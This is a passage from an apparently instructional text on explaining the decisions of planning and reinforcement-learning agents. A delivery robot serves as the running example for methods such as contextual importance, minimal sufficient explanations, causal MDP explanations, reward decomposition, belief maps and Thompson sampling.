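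The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher with the explanations (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). In the fitted model, a typical participant's chance of being right rose from 68 to 89 per cent when the plan matched the preferences, and from 44 to 75 per cent when it did not. The second improvement is more important, because people without explanations tended to approve of whatever the robot proposed. Participants' confidence also rose by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

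This is better evidence than ratings of trust, because the task had right answers. The explanations were also faithful, because the planner did minimise the weighted sum. An agent that has learned only a single value for each action, combining all the outcomes, can't report them separately. The participants, however, had no way to check the estimates. If a robot underestimates the collisions on its route, a clear explanation of the trade-off will make the error more persuasive.

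### Contextual importance and utility

When the value of an option comes from a formula or program too complicated to break into measurable qualities, we can still vary its inputs and watch the result. Kary Främling proposed a method for this in 1992, originally to explain the recommendations of decision support systems, according to *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (2024). The method gives two numbers for each feature. Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, defines them as follows:

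CIᵢ = (umaxᵢ − uminᵢ) / (umax − umin)

CUᵢ = (u − uminᵢ) / (umaxᵢ − uminᵢ)

Here u is the utility of the actual output. Utility ranges from uminᵢ to umaxᵢ when only feature i changes, and from umin to umax when all the features can change. Contextual importance (CI) is the share of the full range that changing feature i can cover in the present situation. Contextual utility (CU) measures how favourable the feature's current value is, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

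Suppose the delivery robot also knows whether the caretaker has gritted the ramp, and the output is the ramp's expected utility. Without grit, the output is 6.8 after a "wet" report and 9.58 after a "dry" one. With grit, it is 9.7 whatever the camera reports. The output's range is therefore 9.7 − 6.8 = 2.9.

| Situation | CI of the report | CU of the report | CI of the grit | CU of the grit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
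| "Wet", no grit | 0.96 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Dry", no grit | 0.96 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| "Wet", grit | 0 | undefined | 1 | 1 |

On the ordinary wet morning, the report is very important and as unfavourable to the ramp as it could be. When the ramp has grit on it, the report has no importance, because a different report would change nothing. Both numbers are ratios of differences in utility, so doubling every utility and adding 5 to each leaves the table unchanged.

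Främling contrasts importance with influence, which compares a feature with a baseline. In a student's average grade, a course's importance is its share of the credits, and its utility is the student's mark. The course's Shapley value is that share multiplied by the difference between the student's mark and the average mark. If a course is worth half the credits and a student gets the average mark, its Shapley value is zero, and the student might conclude that the course didn't matter. Främling also defines a "contextual influence", CIᵢ × (CUᵢ − 0.5), with a fixed baseline halfway between worst and best. For the camera report on the ordinary wet morning, it is 0.96 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.48.

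*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision Support System in the Medical Domain* compared Främling's method with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the program's behaviour near the case in question. Three groups of 20 people without medical training each used one kind of explanation. Främling's explanations supported their decisions best and were the most understandable, but with such small groups the result is encouraging rather than conclusive.

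The score is accurate only if the program finds the output's true extremes. If a feature has only a few possible values, the program tries them all. If it is numerical, the program tries the lowest value, the highest and a random sample in between, which gives exact extremes if the output only rises or only falls as the feature increases. But, as with the road signs, changing one feature alone can create situations that never occur, and a learned model may give absurd outputs for them. The formula also ignores how likely each value is, so a feature can score high because of a very rare value. Before relying on a high score, an investigator should check whether the robot could ever encounter the values that produced the two extremes.

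## Explaining one decision in a long sequence

So far the delivery robot has made one delivery at a time. Suppose it now has to deliver one parcel in the morning and another that afternoon, and a fall in the morning disables it until the next day. The second parcel then stays undelivered, which has a utility of 0. The afternoon floor is slippery with probability 0.1, whether or not it was slippery in the morning, and all the other numbers are as before.

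If the robot is still running in the afternoon, it can expect 8.884 from the second delivery, averaged over "wet" and "dry" reports. This morning the camera reports "wet". The corridor is worth 7 + 8.884 = 15.884. The robot has only a 0.8933 chance of getting up the ramp without falling, so the ramp is worth 6.8 + 0.8933 × 8.884 ≈ 14.736.

The robot takes the corridor, as it did with a single parcel, but mostly for a different reason. The corridor's lead has grown from 0.2 to 1.148, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the afternoon. An explanation that mentioned only the morning delivery would omit most of the reason for the choice. In a sequence of hundreds of decisions, the immediate reward may even favour the option that the agent rejects.

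### The Bellman equation and action values

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a sequence of decisions. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) defines an MDP by six items, ⟨S, A, P, R, d, γ⟩.

- S is the set of states. The robot's state consists of the time of day, the latest camera report and the result of the last delivery.
- A is the set of actions, here the ramp and the corridor.
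- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The robot's rewards are its utilities.
- d(s) is the probability of starting in state s.
- γ is the discount factor. It can be 1 for the robot because its day has a fixed end.

The value of a state, V*(s), is the total reward that the agent can expect from there if it always chooses well. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

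V*(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V*(s′)]

In words, a state is worth the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. V* appears on both sides of the equation because each state's value depends on the values of the states that can follow it. If the problem has a fixed end, a program can therefore work backwards. For the robot, it first finds the afternoon's value, 8.884, and then uses it to calculate the morning's. If the problem has no end, the program can use value iteration, which starts from a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values barely change.

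Leaving out the maximum gives the action value, the total that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and chooses well afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ V*(s′)]

The figures 15.884 and 14.736 are action values. The best action is the one with the highest action value, just as the best option in a single decision is the one with the highest expected utility. But an action value is harder to tie to concrete outcomes, because it combines every later state, choice and reward into one number. It also holds only if the agent keeps following its policy.

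### The smallest set of reasons that proves a choice

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, break action values down into events that people can count. Given a policy π and a starting state s₀, they compute λ(s′), the expected number of visits to each state s′:

λ(s′) = δ(s′, s₀) + γ Σ_s P(s′ | s, π(s)) λ(s)

Here δ(s′, s₀) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. The second term adds up the ways of arriving from other states. If γ is below 1, later visits count for less, as if the process had a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. Adding up the visits to all states with the same reward r gives λᵣ, and the policy's value is the sum of λᵣ × r over all the rewards. The counts for the robot's day, starting from the "wet" report, are:

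| Result | Utility | Expected number, corridor first | Expected number, ramp first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early arrival | 10 | 0.72 | 1.54 |
| Late arrival | 7 | 1.27 | 0.24 |
| Fall | −20 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Parcel undelivered after an earlier fall | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

The program puts such counts into one of three sentence templates. It uses the first to say that the action leads to a result about λ times, more (or fewer) than any other action does. It uses the second to say that the count is as high (or low) as for any other action, and the third to give the count without a comparison. The program uses the first template only when the difference is large, by default a factor of two.

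A single sentence of this kind can be true of a bad action. The ramp, for instance, leads to more early arrivals than the corridor. Khan and colleagues therefore look for a set of sentences that proves the action to be the best. They assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, by giving it the lowest possible reward, r_min. An explanation E is then worth

V_E = Σ_(i in E) λᵢ rᵢ + Σ_(j not in E) λⱼ r_min

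E is sufficient if V_E is higher than Q*(s₀, a) for every other action a. It is minimal if no sufficient explanation has fewer terms. The search for a minimal sufficient explanation is short.

1. Compute the gain from including each term, λᵢ × (rᵢ − r_min).
2. Sort the terms by gain, largest first.
3. Add terms in that order until V_E exceeds the value of the next best action.

For the robot, r_min is −20. Late arrivals have the largest gain, 1.27 × 27 ≈ 34.3, but with these alone V_E is only about −5.7. Adding early arrivals raises V_E to 15.884, which exceeds the ramp's 14.736. The explanation is therefore that the corridor leads to about 1.27 late arrivals, more than the ramp, and about 0.72 early ones, fewer than the ramp.

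These two sentences prove that the corridor is better, but most listeners would take them as an argument for the ramp. They leave out falls because a fall has the lowest reward, so mentioning it gains nothing. The designers can avoid this by splitting the reward into one variable for deliveries and another for falls, each with its own minimum. "No fall" then has the largest gain, 1.99 × 20 ≈ 39.8, and comes first in an explanation with three terms. Khan and colleagues' method allows this split, but a person has to choose it.

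### Course advice and handwashing

Khan and colleagues tested the method on two problems. In one, an MDP recommends pairs of elective courses to students, who have three terms to pass six electives and cover three subject areas. In the other, a system prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands, and the explanations are for their carers.

| | Course advice | Handwashing |
| --- | --- | --- |
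| States | 117.4 million | 207,360 |
| Steps ahead | 3 | 100 |
| Terms available | 4 | 19 |
| Starting states tested | 182 | 382 |
| Terms needed | 1 (134 cases) or 2 (48 cases) | 2 (142), 3 (94), 4 (119), 5 (2) or 6 (25) |
| Time per explanation | About 1 second | About 4 seconds |

The explanations were usually longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best, so an explanation's length is a rough sign of how close the choice was. In the course problem, the second-best action was worth on average 46 per cent as much as the best when the explanation needed one term, and 81 per cent when it needed two.

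The researchers also showed recommendations to 37 computer science students at the University of Waterloo. Each student judged two explanations from human advisers and three from the program, which gave 111 judgements of the program's explanations. In 59 per cent of these, the student understood the explanation without further information, and in 71 per cent the explanation provided extra information that helped with the decision. But in 69 per cent the student wanted to know more, usually about things the model left out, such as interests, career plans and how hard a course was. Students initially disagreed with 26 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds in nine cases.

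When asked which explanations were most convincing, 57 per cent of the students chose the program's and the advisers' together, 32 per cent the advisers' alone and 11 per cent the program's alone. This supports using the program alongside an adviser. It is weaker evidence that the explanations improve decisions, because the study relied on students' opinions and had no group that saw recommendations without explanations. Nine students changed their minds, which shows that the explanations could be persuasive, but nobody checked whether those students were better off.

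The method also needs a complete model. For the course problem, Khan and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from the records of 14,000 students and solved for the best policy before generating any explanations. In a later paper, *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, they concede that their explanations cannot justify the transition probabilities or the rewards. If the records overstate a student's chance of passing a course, the count in the explanation will contain the same error. Some students noticed this problem and asked how large the sample was.

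Even a correct count is hard for a listener to verify, since computing it means following the policy through all its possible futures. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, call the difference in reasoning ability between the program and the listener an inferential capability gap. They simplify the model until the listener can follow it, while preserving the fact that answers the question. In their example, a robot chef reports that it can't bake a cake. The full planning problem includes the robot's arm movements and the chance that things will slip. Leaving both out makes the problem simpler, but the robot still can't bake the cake because mixing the batter requires a whisk and it has none. The listener needs to check only the mixing step. The method still requires a model of the task, preferably one that lists the conditions and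 effects of each action.

### Finding causes inside the planning computation

Khan and colleagues explain every choice through rewards, but Nashed and colleagues can look for the reason in any part of an MDP because they treat the computation of the policy as a structural causal model. The model's variables include state features, rewards, transition probabilities and the values of future states, and its equations are the steps a planner uses to compute the policy from them. They use this model to explain why the policy assigns one action to the current state rather than another.

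To test a feature of the state, the program keeps the policy fixed and changes the situation, as in the earlier replay with a "dry" report. To test a reward or a transition probability, it keeps the situation fixed, changes the number and recomputes the policy. With two parcels, the ramp is the best choice only if the utility of a fall is above about −8.9, compared with −18.1 for one parcel, because a fall in the morning also makes the robot miss its afternoon delivery. The new figure includes the effect of a milder penalty on the robot's afternoon choices.

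Nashed and colleagues formally test for causes using earlier versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause. Their algorithm, MeanRESP, also gives each cause a responsibility score. A change to one variable counts as 1 if it reverses the choice by itself, and as 1/(1 + k) if it does so only together with changes to k other variables. MeanRESP averages these values over many combinations of changes, so a variable with a score of zero is not a cause.

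The paper's example is a robot at a fork. If it goes left, it has a 0.4 chance of reaching a goal worth 80 and a 0.6 chance of reaching one worth −50. If it goes right, it almost always reaches a goal worth −40, with a 0.01 chance of reaching one worth 100. The robot goes left, and the framework produces four kinds of reason for that choice.

| Kind of reason | Causes of going left (responsibility) |
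| --- | --- |
| State features | The robot's position (0.60), and being on ordinary ground rather than at a repair station |
| Rewards | The −40 goal on the right (0.55) and the 80 goal on the left (0.30) |
| Transition probabilities | The odds on the right (0.66) and on the left (0.56) |
| Values of future states | The path to the goal worth 80 |

All four are true, and they suit different listeners. The reward analysis can also show an engineer that something is wrong with the rewards. In the version of the problem used for the last three rows, the robot loses 1 point for a repair. When the researchers made it gain 2 points instead, the goal worth 80 stopped being a cause. The robot still went left, but only to reach a repair station, where it could collect points repeatedly.

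### Exact and approximate searches for causes

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* presented the first version of the framework, which already had an exact method for problems with a limited number of steps. The causal graph of such a problem has a set of layers for each step, and the program traces causes back through them. For a problem without an end, the program cuts the graph off after a chosen number of steps and removes any loops, so the result is approximate.

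Exact searches soon become impractical. Eight features with 20 possible values each have 20⁸ combinations, or about 26 billion. The 2025 paper therefore analyses a sampling version of MeanRESP. This version never reports a false cause, because it gives a positive score only when it has found changes that meet the definition. It can miss a cause, but Nashed and colleagues show that the probability of missing one with responsibility ρ after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. If ρ is 0.1, the probability of missing the cause after 50 samples is at most about 0.5 per cent.

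On Lunar Lander, a simple simulation of a spacecraft landing, the exact version's running time rose steeply with the number of features (up to eight) and the number of values per feature (up to 20), while the sampling version stayed efficient. The test covered only single-feature causes, which favours the exact version, so the difference would be larger in a search for combinations. In a comparison across four simulated environments, the results changed little after about 2,000 samples.

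The framework needs an explicit MDP to analyse rewards and transition probabilities. If a neural network has learned the policy, the program can still change what the network observes, but it has no separate world model to alter.

### What people preferred

In the first of two user studies, 189 people watched three clips of a simulated car on a motorway. After each clip they ranked seven explanations by how well they thought each would help someone understand the car. Four came from the causal framework, one for each kind of reason. The other three came from older methods, including Khan and colleagues', which select reasons without a formal test of cause. The ranking, from best to worst, was:

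1. causal explanations by state features and by future states (tied)
2. an older method that uses state features
3. causal explanations by rewards and by transition probabilities (tied)
4. Khan and colleagues' method, which uses rewards
5. an older method that uses transition probabilities

Within each kind of reason, people preferred the causal version. In one case, the older state-feature explanation was that the car had moved to the right because it was in the left lane. The causal version added that a collision in the left lane was about two seconds away and that the right lane was empty.

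The kind of reason mattered too. The older method that used state features did better than the causal explanations that used rewards or transition probabilities, so people apparently prefer reasons about the road to reasons about the planner's numbers. The study was a less fair test of the older methods as complete systems, because the researchers put every reason into the same "The car did this because…" sentence. Khan and colleagues' method was designed to report counts and comparisons, so the study tested its choice of reasons more than its explanations.

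In the second study, 199 people rated single explanations for their effect on trust and understanding, and for whether an explanation was necessary. Half imagined being a passenger with no control, and half imagined being a driver who could take over. The two groups differed significantly only on explanations based on future states (p = 0.005, against a threshold of 0.0125). The drivers also said whether they would take over after seeing each explanation. Explanations based on state features led to the fewest requests to take over, and those based on rewards led to the most. This doesn't show which explanations were better, since taking over is sometimes the right thing to do.

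### Splitting the reward into types

To keep a learned action value from lumping all the outcomes together, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into types that mean something to people. If C is the set of types, then

R(s, a) = Σ_(c in C) R_c(s, a) and Q(s, a) = Σ_(c in C) Q_c(s, a)

The agent keeps a separate action value for each type and chooses the action with the highest sum. For the delivery robot on the wet morning with two parcels, the types could be deliveries and falls.

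| | Deliveries | Falls | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 16.088 | −0.204 | 15.884 |
| Ramp | 17.052 | −2.316 | 14.736 |
| Difference | −0.964 | +2.112 | +1.148 |

The last row is a reward difference explanation. By taking the corridor, the robot loses about 1 unit on deliveries and gains about 2 on falls. This is a better answer than the two sentences about late and early arrivals because it states the trade-off directly.

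With ten or twenty types, the row of differences becomes hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also define a minimal sufficient explanation as the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Khan and colleagues define the term differently. Here the advantage on falls is enough by itself, because it is 2.112 and the disadvantages total 0.964.

The decomposition doesn't require a model of how the world changes, because an agent can learn each Q_c from experience. However, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the designer must split the reward before the agent starts learning, so the method doesn't help with an agent already trained on a single total. The rewards of each type must also add up to the total, so a reward for being both early and undamaged needs its own type. Learned values may also be wrong. If the robot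 has rarely fallen, its estimate for falls will be poor, and the table won't show that this estimate is less reliable than the others.

The separate values also don't show when things happen. The ramp's −2.316 for falls combines about −2.13 for this morning's run with about −0.18 for the afternoon. That survey concludes that explanations based on rewards may help laypeople understand an agent's objectives but need further steps before anyone can act on them. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), several later projects combine decomposition with other kinds of explanation. Developers can also use decomposition. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds it to a broad class of learning algorithms so that designers can see which part of the reward causes problems.

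### When the agent cannot see the state

An MDP assumes that the agent knows its state, but the delivery robot never sees whether the floor is slippery. In the example with two parcels, this didn't matter because the floor's condition in the afternoon was independent of its condition in the morning, so the latest camera report contained everything relevant. If the floor stays the same all day, the morning's report is still evidence in the afternoon, and the robot has to combine both reports.

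The standard approach is to replace the hidden state with a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible state in light of everything observed so far. After taking action a and receiving observation o, the agent updates its belief b:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The sum gives the probability of each next state based on the old belief, and the first factor increases the relative weight of states that fit the new observation. The agent can then plan as if the belief were an ordinary state.

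Suppose the robot has one parcel and can take a second picture of the ramp before it sets off. If the camera's errors in the two pictures are independent, the results are:

| Reports | Probability that the floor is slippery | Expected utility of the ramp | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Wet" | 0.33 | 6.8 | Corridor |
| "Wet", then "wet" | 0.69 | 3.7 | Corridor |
| "Wet", then "dry" | 0.06 | 9.2 | Ramp |

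The robot's decision is better explained by its history of observations than by its belief that the floor was slippery with probability 0.69. Both pictures showed a wet floor, and the robot would have taken the ramp if either had shown a dry one. The probability alone is not much use as an explanation, because it is another hidden quantity that the observations have to justify. The explanation should also state the assumption that errors in the two pictures are independent. If glare from a window caused the first report of a wet floor, it probably caused the second, and two reports are then hardly better evidence than one.

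Belief states also make it possible to explain an action by the information it could provide. After one "wet" report, a second picture will show "dry" with a probability of about 0.57, and the robot can then use the ramp. Looking again is therefore worth 0.43 × 7 + 0.57 × 9.2 ≈ 8.2, minus the penalty for the delay, compared with 7 for going straight to the corridor. The robot stopped in front of the ramp because a second picture might have changed its route. A list of the rewards the picture earned would leave out this reason, since the picture earns no reward of its own.

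The methods above mostly avoid this problem. The original handwashing system was a partially observable MDP, but Khan and colleagues converted it to an ordinary one by assuming that the system could observe everything. They explain in their later paper that if nobody can observe the states, it isn't obvious how to explain a choice by how often the agent will visit them. Nashed and colleagues think their sampling method could in principle handle partial observation, but they don't test it. The lowest-ranked method in their first study came from research on partially observable MDPs and explains choices by the likelihood of events or the strength of beliefs. They had adapted the method, so its last place is only weak evidence against such explanations, though the ranking fits Miller's finding that people prefer causes to probabilities.

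### Several agents at once

Other agents make a decision harder to explain, because each one reacts to the rest. A car may change lanes because the driver in front is slowing down, perhaps to turn. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that a fixed causal graph of such a scene would become very large and need frequent rebuilding. Their system, CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems), uses simulation instead.

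1. Go back to a moment before the action that needs explaining.
2. From there, simulate many possible futures, 100 in their tests. The other cars' goals and paths vary from one simulation to the next.
3. Record whether the car takes the action in each future, what the other cars do, and how the car scores on travel time, collisions and other components of its reward.
4. Rank the possible causes by how strongly they go together with the action.

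The last step follows Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people pick causes by imagining alternatives close to what happened and noticing which factors vary with the result. CEMA uses this theory to produce two kinds of answer. To explain the purpose of an action, it compares the average rewards in futures with and without the action. To explain the influence of other cars, it fits a simple statistical model, logistic regression, that predicts the action from what those cars do, treating the period before the action separately from the period after it starts.

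In one scenario, another car cuts in front of the self-driving car and slows down to turn right. The self-driving car changes lanes. When asked why the car changed lanes, CEMA answers that this reduces the time to the destination. When asked why it reduces the time, CEMA answers that the other car will be slower. It also answers questions that name an alternative action, or foil, such as why the car isn't going straight on.

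CEMA's answers matched experts' explanations in all four scenarios. When the researchers increased the number of vehicles in the first scenario to 20, CEMA still found the main causes among 180 features, most of them irrelevant. It also found them with far fewer than 100 simulations.

Both comparisons are between simulations in which the action occurred and those in which it did not, so the distinction between do(ramp) and observing a ramp run applies here too. If whatever led the simulated car to change lanes also affected its travel time, the difference in average travel time would not be the effect of changing lanes. To identify a purpose, CEMA goes back only to the moment just before the action, so both groups share the same past. This reduces the problem, but anything that varies after that moment could still affect both the choice and the result.

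Gyevnar and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate CEMA's explanations and the best of those written by 54 other people on a five-point scale. The average rating was about 3.3. When the researchers didn't label which explanations came from CEMA, people rated the human ones 0.22 points lower (p < 0.05). When the researchers did label them, CEMA's explanations were not rated significantly worse. People therefore rated CEMA's explanations about as highly as those of ordinary people, but the comparison doesn't show how they would fare against explanations by driving experts.

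The evidence on trust is weaker. Half the participants answered questions about trust before they saw any explanations and half afterwards, and the second group's trust was 0.11 points higher (p < 0.05). But that group had read human explanations as well as CEMA's, so the difference can't be attributed to CEMA's alone. Participants who rated CEMA's explanations highly also trusted self-driving cars more, but this might only be because people who already like such cars rate explanations about them more favorably.

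CEMA needs less prior knowledge than a method that analyses a complete MDP, because it can use any program that simulates plausible futures. Designers still have to choose features that people understand, such as "slower than us", and the simulator has to be good enough. Gyevnar and colleagues tested the effect of a weaker simulator by making its predictions of other cars vaguer, which hardly changed the ranking of causes. A simulator that made wrong predictions with high confidence would be a greater danger. If it never predicted that a driver might brake for a cyclist, no simulated future would contain that event, so CEMA could not identify it as a cause.

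## What a learned policy cannot tell us

Most of the methods described so far need a model of what each action leads to. A learning agent may choose well without one. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways for an agent to learn by reinforcement. A model-based agent estimates how often each action leads to each state and what reward it brings, and uses these estimates to work out a policy. A model-free agent skips the estimates and learns the value of each action directly from the rewards it receives.

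Q-learning, a common model-free method, keeps a table with one number for each combination of state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent updates the number:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α determines how far the stored value moves towards the latest result. With one parcel, the delivery robot makes a single decision, so there is no later value to add and the term in brackets becomes r − Q(s, a). If α is 1/n on the nth run, the stored value is the average utility of all the runs so far.

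Suppose the robot has learned this way, and fell on 107 of 1,000 practice runs up the ramp after "wet" reports. The average for the ramp is (893 × 10 − 107 × 20) / 1,000 ≈ 6.8. The table holds 6.8 for the ramp and 7 for the corridor, so the robot correctly takes the corridor. But the table contains only an average that the falls lowered, not the probability or utility of a fall.

In another building, the ramp is never slippery but takes slightly longer than the corridor, so every ramp run is worth 6.8. A robot trained there ends up with the same table. Gritting the ramp would help in the first building but not in the second. An observer who sees only an agent's choices cannot determine its rewards, but here even an engineer who read everything the robot has stored would not know why the ramp scored badly.

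Without a model, the robot also adapts more slowly to change. If a caretaker grits the ramp, a robot with a causal model can calculate at once that the ramp is now worth 9.7. The model-free robot would need nearly 80 runs on the gritted ramp before its average rose above 7.

### Why the values are not enough

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that, after training, no method can reliably use an agent's values to recover the outcomes it expects. Their proof uses a small example.

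1. The agent starts at s₀ and moves up to s₁ or down to s₂. Neither move earns anything.
2. From s₁, moving up earns 2 and moving down earns 1. From s₂, moving down earns 2 and moving up earns 1.
3. After learning, both first moves have a value of 2, because each allows the agent to earn 2 on the next move. "Up, up" and "down, down" are equally good plans.
4. The value of s₀ is therefore 2 whichever plan the agent will follow.
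5. A method that infers the agent's plan from this value must give the same answer for an agent that goes up and one that goes down, so it is wrong about one of them.

Yau and colleagues state the result for any MDP with more than one optimal policy. It rules out, for example, training a program to predict an agent's future from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar values.

The impossibility result has limits. Someone who knows where each move leads can look up the values at s₁ and s₂ and see that an agent that has gone up will go up again. Someone with a simulator can also run the agent and watch what it does. Yau and colleagues reply that a simulation shows how the agent behaves now, which may differ from the experience that shaped its values. The environment may have changed since training, the learning method may be biased, or the agent may have learned from too few examples.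 In those cases, a simulation can correctly predict what the agent will do without showing the agent's reason for doing it.

The delivery robot's ambiguity doesn't even require two equally good plans. It arises because different sets of outcomes can have the same average.

### Recording expected states during training

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to save the missing information while the agent learns. Alongside the values, the program keeps a "belief map", H. For each action in each state, the map holds the number of times the agent can expect to visit every state and take every action afterwards, with later visits discounted. These are much like the visit counts that Khan and colleagues computed from a known model, but here the agent learns them from experience. The update rule is:

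H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [1_(s,a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here a* is the action with the highest value in s′, and 1_(s,a) is a table that is 1 for the state and action just visited and 0 everywhere else. The rule is the same as Q-learning's, except that it adds a visit where Q-learning adds a reward. It doesn't change what the agent learns to do.

Multiplying each expected visit count by its reward and adding up the results gives exactly the agent's value. The proof is by induction: the value table and the visit table agree when both start at zero, and every update preserves that agreement. The guarantee holds only if the agent stores its values in a table, both tables start at zero, and the state and action determine the reward. If the visit table starts with random numbers instead, it may disagree with the values at first, but it still converges to the true visit counts.

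The delivery robot violates the third condition, because a ramp run sometimes earns 10 and sometimes −20. Blackjack has the same problem, which Yau and colleagues solved by adding separate end states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. The robot could have end states for "early", "late" and "fallen". After a "wet" report, the map for the ramp would then contain 0.893 visits to "early" and 0.107 to "fallen". This gives a value of 0.893 × 10 + 0.107 × (−20) ≈ 6.8. In the building with the long ramp, the map would contain one visit to a "slightly late" state worth 6.8. An engineer could then tell the two robots apart, but only if the designers had added the right end states.

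The idea is close to an older one, the successor representation, which also counts expected future states but is meant to help agents learn in changing environments. A designer could combine the newer idea with splitting the reward into types.

Yau and colleagues tried belief maps on three standard problems. In blackjack, they compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of past games. The second agent's map showed that it stopped taking cards too early because its values gave too much weight to going bust. A simulation with fair cards would not have shown this mistaken expectation.

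In the taxi problem, an agent collects a passenger on a small grid and drives to a destination. At one point, the maps for the best two actions showed different routes of equal value, which is an actual instance of the ambiguity in the proof. At another point, the map showed that the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck in place. In the third problem, balancing a pole on a cart, the map was more spread out than the agent's actual path. Yau and colleagues think this is because the agent saw only a coarse version of the cart's state and so faced more uncertainty than there was in the simulator.

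These tests show that the maps can help researchers find faults, but no users took part. The method also scales badly. The taxi problem has 500 states and six actions, which make 3,000 state-action pairs, so a full map needs nine million entries. For larger problems, a second neural network can learn an approximate map, but networks start with random weights, so the guarantee no longer holds. Yau and colleagues warn that an incorrect map could lead people to "fix" behaviour that was fine, or to blame the wrong party for an accident. They suggest mapping human concepts instead of raw states, so that a chess program could explain a move by pointing to the pinned knight it expects later.

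They call the contents of the map "intended outcomes", but an agent can expect an outcome without intending it. On dry mornings, for example, the map for the ramp includes 0.014 falls. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test for intention: an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make that action at least as good as the one it chose. A corridor that guaranteed early arrival would be worth 10, more than the ramp's 9.58, so the robot took the ramp in order to arrive early. A corridor that guaranteed a fall would be worth −20, so the robot did not intend to fall. Applying the test requires a model of what the agent believes its actions cause, which a table of values doesn't provide.

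### Choosing in order to learn

A model-free agent can only learn about actions that it tries. Many such agents therefore follow an "epsilon-greedy" rule, in which they pick an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise take the one with the highest value. If ε is 10 per cent and there are two actions, half of the random picks are the better action, so the agent takes the worse one 5 per cent of the time.

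Suppose the learning robot goes up the ramp after a "wet" report. The true answer to "Why the ramp rather than the corridor?" is that the robot explores by picking a route at random on one morning in ten, and this was one of those mornings. An answer that cited the parcel, the floor or the time saved would be false. About five of every 95 corridor runs also result from a random pick, and nobody can tell which ones unless the program logs when it explores.

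Without exploration, the robot would never find out that the ramp now has grit on it. That explains why the designers included the rule, but not why the robot explored today. How much of an agent's behaviour exploration explains also depends on the exploration rate, which often changes during training. Yau and colleagues' blackjack agent chose entirely at random at first and ended up exploring 5 per cent of the time, so exploration explains almost all of its early choices but very few of its later ones.

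An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, so the agent's uncertainty is itself the reason for its choice. Suppose the robot knows from its utilities that the ramp is better if the fall rate after a "wet" report is below 0.10. It starts by treating all fall rates as equally likely, and then falls on 16 of 150 ramp runs. Its beliefs about the fall rate now follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions, with a 34 per cent probability that the rate is below 0.10. On the next wet morning, the robot draws a rate at random from this distribution and takes the ramp if the draw is below 0.10, so it has a 34 per cent chance of taking the ramp.

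If the robot had instead fallen on 1,600 of 15,000 runs, the observed fall rate would be the same, but the chance of taking the ramp would be about 0.3 per cent. The camera report and the utilities are also the same in both cases, so only the robot's uncertainty can explain why it tries the ramp so much more often in the first case. This explanation is easy to check by counting the runs and falls. It explains why the chance was 34 per cent, but not why this morning's draw came out as it did.

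The two rules also lead to different losses. A robot that always explores on 10 per cent of mornings takes the ramp on 5 per cent of wet mornings and loses 0.2 units each time, an average of 0.01 units per wet morning for as long as it runs. Cox reports that in several classes of problem, the total loss with Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss shrinks towards zero. He also describes methods that bar an agent from trying potentially catastrophic actions. Such an agent may avoid an option because its designers never allowed it to test that option.

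### What a learning system should disclose

Cox's list of disclosures, introduced earlier, also covers agents that are still learning. The right-hand column shows the list filled in for the delivery robot after its 150 runs.

| What to disclose | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the choice comes from full optimisation, heuristic search or exploration | Exploration by Thompson sampling, with a 34 per cent chance of the ramp |
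| Whether it rests on a validated causal model, an assumed one, an uncertain one learned from data, or trial and error alone | Trial and error: 16 falls in 150 ramp runs after "wet" reports |
| How uncertain the best choice is, and how the search allowed for risk and safety | A 34 per cent probability that the ramp is better; no ramp trials when people are on it |
| If the system used a heuristic, a limit on regret or another guarantee where possible | An expected loss of about 0.3 units on the next wet morning, compared with knowing the better route |

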